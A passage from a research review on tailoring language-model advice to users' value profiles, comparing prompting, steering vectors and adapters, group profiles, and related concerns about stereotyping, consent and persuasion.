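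The prompt then describes the user as someone who strongly values caring and achievement, and defines both. It also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores as lower priorities. In this example, it lists tradition.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only two values because adding more steering vectors tended to weaken the effect of each one and make the text less coherent. They used the same number for prompts and fine-tuning to compare the methods fairly.

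When few of the relevant values are above the user's average, applying the formula literally could select a value unrelated to the question. An irrelevant value scores 0, which is higher than the negative score of a relevant value below the average.

### What the selection gained

Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios for the study, in each of which someone asks for advice about a conflict between two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle. The researchers used most of these for training and tuning and kept 132 for the final test. From 959 people in a nationally representative US sample, they chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight with each of the 19 values ranked first. Pairing every profile with every test scenario gave 20,064 responses for each personalized method on the main model, Llama-3.1-8B.

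The strongest method uses fine-tuning as well as a prompt. For each value, the researchers trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights) on about 137 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair expresses the value and the other doesn't. The software then combines the adapters for the two selected values.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between the user's profile and the values in the response, and the judge's 1-to-5 rating of the response's logic.

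| What the model received | Llama: correlation | Llama: logic | Qwen3-8B: correlation | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Prompt and steering vectors | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 | – |
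| Prompt and adapters | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 | – |

Two selected values gave a better match than the full profile on all three models, which is good evidence that more information about a user doesn't always improve the match. But the advantage depends on the list of lower priorities. When the researchers removed that list from the Llama prompt, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with the full profile. Apparently the prompt had to specify which relevant values to play down as well as which to favour.

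Adapters improved the match further but somewhat weakened the reasoning. Human readers' logic ratings fell less than the judge's, from 4.10 for the unmodified model to 3.88 with the prompt and adapters. On Qwen, adapters improved the match only slightly beyond what the prompt achieved, and steering vectors did not improve it further. The vectors also lowered the logic rating from 3.49 to 2.74, although the researchers had tuned them less carefully for Qwen.

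People could also detect the effect of the prompt, but barely. On a scale from 1 to 6, their ratings of the targeted values rose from 4.44 to 4.62, a difference of 0.19 before rounding. Ratings of other relevant values rose by 0.01, and those of irrelevant values did not change. This selectivity matters because, as *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) argues, a user's weights mean nothing in practice if every request raises all values alike. The human ratings of values did not cover the adapters, so only the judge's scores support the larger gains.

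### Two values, one strength

Selecting values determines which ones to emphasize but not how strongly. In the invented profile, caring scores 1.7 and achievement 0.7, yet the prompt describes both as strongly valued. A user with those two scores reversed would get the same prompt. The steering vectors for the two values also use the same coefficient. The method therefore does little to set the relative weights for someone who wants family at 4 and ambition at 2.

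The main measure, Spearman correlation, drops only slightly when a response gives equal strength to values ranked next to each other in the profile. Suppose six values are relevant and a response expresses the user's top two equally strongly, the middle two moderately and the bottom two weakly. Its correlation with the profile is 0.96, even though the two values in each pair should differ in strength. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the values' proportions, fell only from 0.176 for the unmodified Llama to 0.126 with the prompt and adapters, so most of the mismatch in proportions remained.

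The test also suited a method that picks two values, because each scenario started from a conflict between two values and the prompt asked for a clear recommendation in two to four sentences. In one example, a user has been offered a six-month residency to document street vendors, but also organizes medication deliveries for three older neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins. In the profile, achievement, self-direction and control of resources are high, and dependability is moderately high. The unmodified model advised staying. With achievement and self-direction as targets, every version of the method favoured the residency, and the version with prompt and adapters suggested delegating the commitments or gradually cutting back. That advice fits the profile's highest values, but moderately high dependability might have led to a condition, such as leaving only once someone had taken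 over the deliveries.

Flat profiles are harder to match. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) cites research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. For such a user, the two selected values may be barely above average, but the prompt still describes them as strongly held.

In the bachelor's thesis *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) multiplied four steering vectors related to toxicity by weights estimated from each user's past choices, then combined them. Users whose preferences were weak or cancelled each other out got a short combined vector and almost no steering. Stretching all the combined vectors to the same length made the results worse. Weak steering for weak preferences seems reasonable, but it leaves those users with the model's default values, which aren't neutral.

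An obvious extension is to set each value's strength in proportion to *sᵥ*, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest value-specific weights as future work. A developer would still have to calibrate the controls together, because cross-effects would otherwise change the proportions.

The limit of two may also be specific to methods that write text under several controls at once. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a method that uses worked examples to compare possible decisions on each attribute and then select one. It reports better accuracy than an earlier approach as the number of attributes grows. Choosing among existing options is easier than writing advice that reflects several values at set strengths, but a developer could generate many drafts and select the one closest to the whole profile.

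### Other ways to use values from a profile

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found that combining steering vectors diluted the values and made the output unstable, so they avoid doing it in *VISPA*. Their software picks the six most relevant of 31 values for a question, and a steered model writes a separate comment for each. A second model can then summarize all six comments, use only the one that fits a requested value, or combine the answers into an estimate of how opinion is divided.

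Each vector can then work without interference, but the second model has to weight the comments. VISPA selects values from the question alone, so two users with opposite profiles would get the same six comments. A developer could tell the second model how much weight to give each comment, but the prompt would again have to specify several strengths, and the strongest value tends to dominate in that case.

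The evidence that selecting values helps is mixed. Zheng and colleagues compared their six selected values with six random ones and with the ten Schwartz values, using six models on health questions. For estimating the spread of opinion, the selected values were best or tied for best on every model. For expressing a requested value, they were best on three models, and the Schwartz values were best on the other three.

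Value selection can also miss issues that matter in a dilemma. In one about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The reference answer listed protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law, but none of VISPA's values directly covers the environment.

The format of the profile also matters, and raw questionnaire answers are a risky substitute for a description in words. Yehudai and colleagues gave seven models either a short description of one dominant value or a completed values questionnaire, then checked whether values predicted behaviour, such as charitable giving, in the same way as in people. The correlation with the human pattern averaged 0.59 with the description and 0.42 with the questionnaire, but models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B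 did slightly better with the questionnaire, while the correlation for Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

A questionnaire can also supply training data. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, fine-tuned three models on ratings of 594 statements about values. To lower one value, they changed its ratings to 1 out of 6 and kept the model's original ratings for the other nine values. They then asked the models to judge everyday conflicts that people had posted on Reddit. For most values, the judgements shifted in the expected direction. Conformity was a clear exception. The models rated it lower on the questionnaire, but their judgements of the conflicts did not shift to match.

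The same training could in principle set every value to its rating in a user's profile. But Nie and colleagues tested only the lowest rating, for one value at a time, and the failure with conformity means a model can match a profile on the questionnaire without matching it in its advice.

### Unequal results across users

An average over 152 profiles hides large differences between users. The next table gives Llama's correlations for people with five different top values.

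| User's most important value | Only the question | Full profile in the prompt | Two values in the prompt | Prompt and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Caring | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Control of resources | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Self-enhancement values, such as achievement and dominance, were the hardest to match. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect the models' cautious and prosocial defaults are the cause. To advise someone who puts dominance first, a model has to rank care for others lower than it normally would. Kim and colleagues found that some models barely lower benevolence when asked to.

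Models' default values differ from most people's. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers from 106 models with those of about 95,000 people. The more advanced models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range, so their defaults are much closer to some users' values than to others'.

However, the prompt and adapters helped the users who started furthest away more than those who put nature first. They raised the correlation by 0.45 for users who put dominance first and 0.52 for those who put resources first, compared with 0.37 for nature. This narrowed the gap between nature and dominance from 0.28 to 0.20. With the full profile in the prompt, the gap widened to 0.38 because users who put dominance first gained almost nothing. Users who put resources first started just as low but gained 0.21 from the full profile, slightly more than the 0.18 for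 nature.

Zhang and colleagues found that situations described in a prompt changed power, stimulation and hedonism the most, and barely changed universalism and benevolence. This is consistent with the large gains for users who put resources or dominance first. But it is weak evidence that such values are easy to raise, because strong pressure in the prompts often lowered self-focused values.

The judge also rated the logic of advice lower when the advice served personally focused values, such as achievement or stimulation. With steering vectors and the prompt, the average was 2.78 out of 5 when both target values were personally focused. The gap was smaller with the prompt alone, at 3.68 compared with 3.86 for socially focused values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the judge gave lower scores partly because of the values themselves. If so, a developer who tunes a system to score well with such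 a judge will unintentionally serve some users worse.

### Profiles of groups

Kim and colleagues built profiles for 22 demographic groups from opinion surveys instead of a values questionnaire. They used 5% of the data from OpinionQA, a set of survey questions. For each question, the VALUEFLOW evaluator scored the group's answer on every value. Scores counted more when the answer was closely related to the value, and the weighted scores were combined into one profile per group. An embedding model that places texts with similar values near each other measured how closely they were related.

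The researchers put each profile in a prompt and asked models to predict the group's most likely answer to a question. The comparison prompt gave only the group's attribute, such as its religion or income.

| Model | Group attribute only | Value profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 56.8% | 59.1% |

The modest averages combine large gains with some losses. For Phi-4, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups and from 42.8% to 52.5% for racial groups, but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% for regions and from 55.3% to 52.5% for income groups. The profile helped most where the model had predicted poorly from the group's attribute.

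Predicting an answer is a much less demanding test than expressing a profile at set strengths. A model can choose the right option while misjudging how much each value matters to the group. If a group is split 55 to 45 on a question, a model that names the larger side is counted as fully correct.

To simulate a divided group, a developer needs several profiles in the right proportions. Yehudai and colleagues built populations from copies of a model, each with a prompt for one dominant value. When every value had an equal share, the relations between values matched the human pattern with an average score of 79.4 out of 100. The score rose to 82.8 when the shares matched how often each value dominates in real people, with copies without a value prompt representing the 53% who have no dominant value.

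### Stereotyping, consent and persuasion

A group profile attributes the same values to everyone in the group. Poole and Jahanbakhsh criticize group-based methods for this reason and use individual profiles instead. Their results support this choice, since telling Llama a user's age, gender, party and ethnicity left the correlation at 0.13. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles may reproduce biases in the data and misrepresent groups. They say their framework is for analysing and comparing values, and they prohibit its use for surveillance or political manipulation, which may limit misuse but doesn't make the profiles more accurate.

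Individual profiles avoid that kind of stereotyping but raise a consent problem, because they are sensitive personal data. A company could infer one from a user's behaviour without showing them a questionnaire. In either case, Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard informed consent as a precondition, and the user must be able to withdraw it. They kept the raw profiles from their study private because the participants had not agreed to publication.

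They consider persuasion the harder problem. Advice that fits a person's values is likely to persuade them, whether the sender wants to help them or sell them something. They argue that no change to the method can remove this risk, because the persuasive power comes from the personalization itself. They propose safeguards in deployment, such as telling users when a system has tailored its content to their values. Disclosure would help users be on their guard, but it wouldn't tell them whose interests the advice serves. Yehudai and colleagues also warn that fraudsters could use value prompts to create convincing false personas, and call for tools to detect them.

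Diaconescu also objects that people who hear only from models with their own values may end up in an echo chamber. The method of Poole and Jahanbakhsh carries this risk because it tells the model to play down relevant values that the user ranks low. Zheng and colleagues recommend showing users several perspectives grounded in different values. For the job abroad, a system could give advice that follows the user's profile and add a short paragraph on what someone who cared more about tradition would say.
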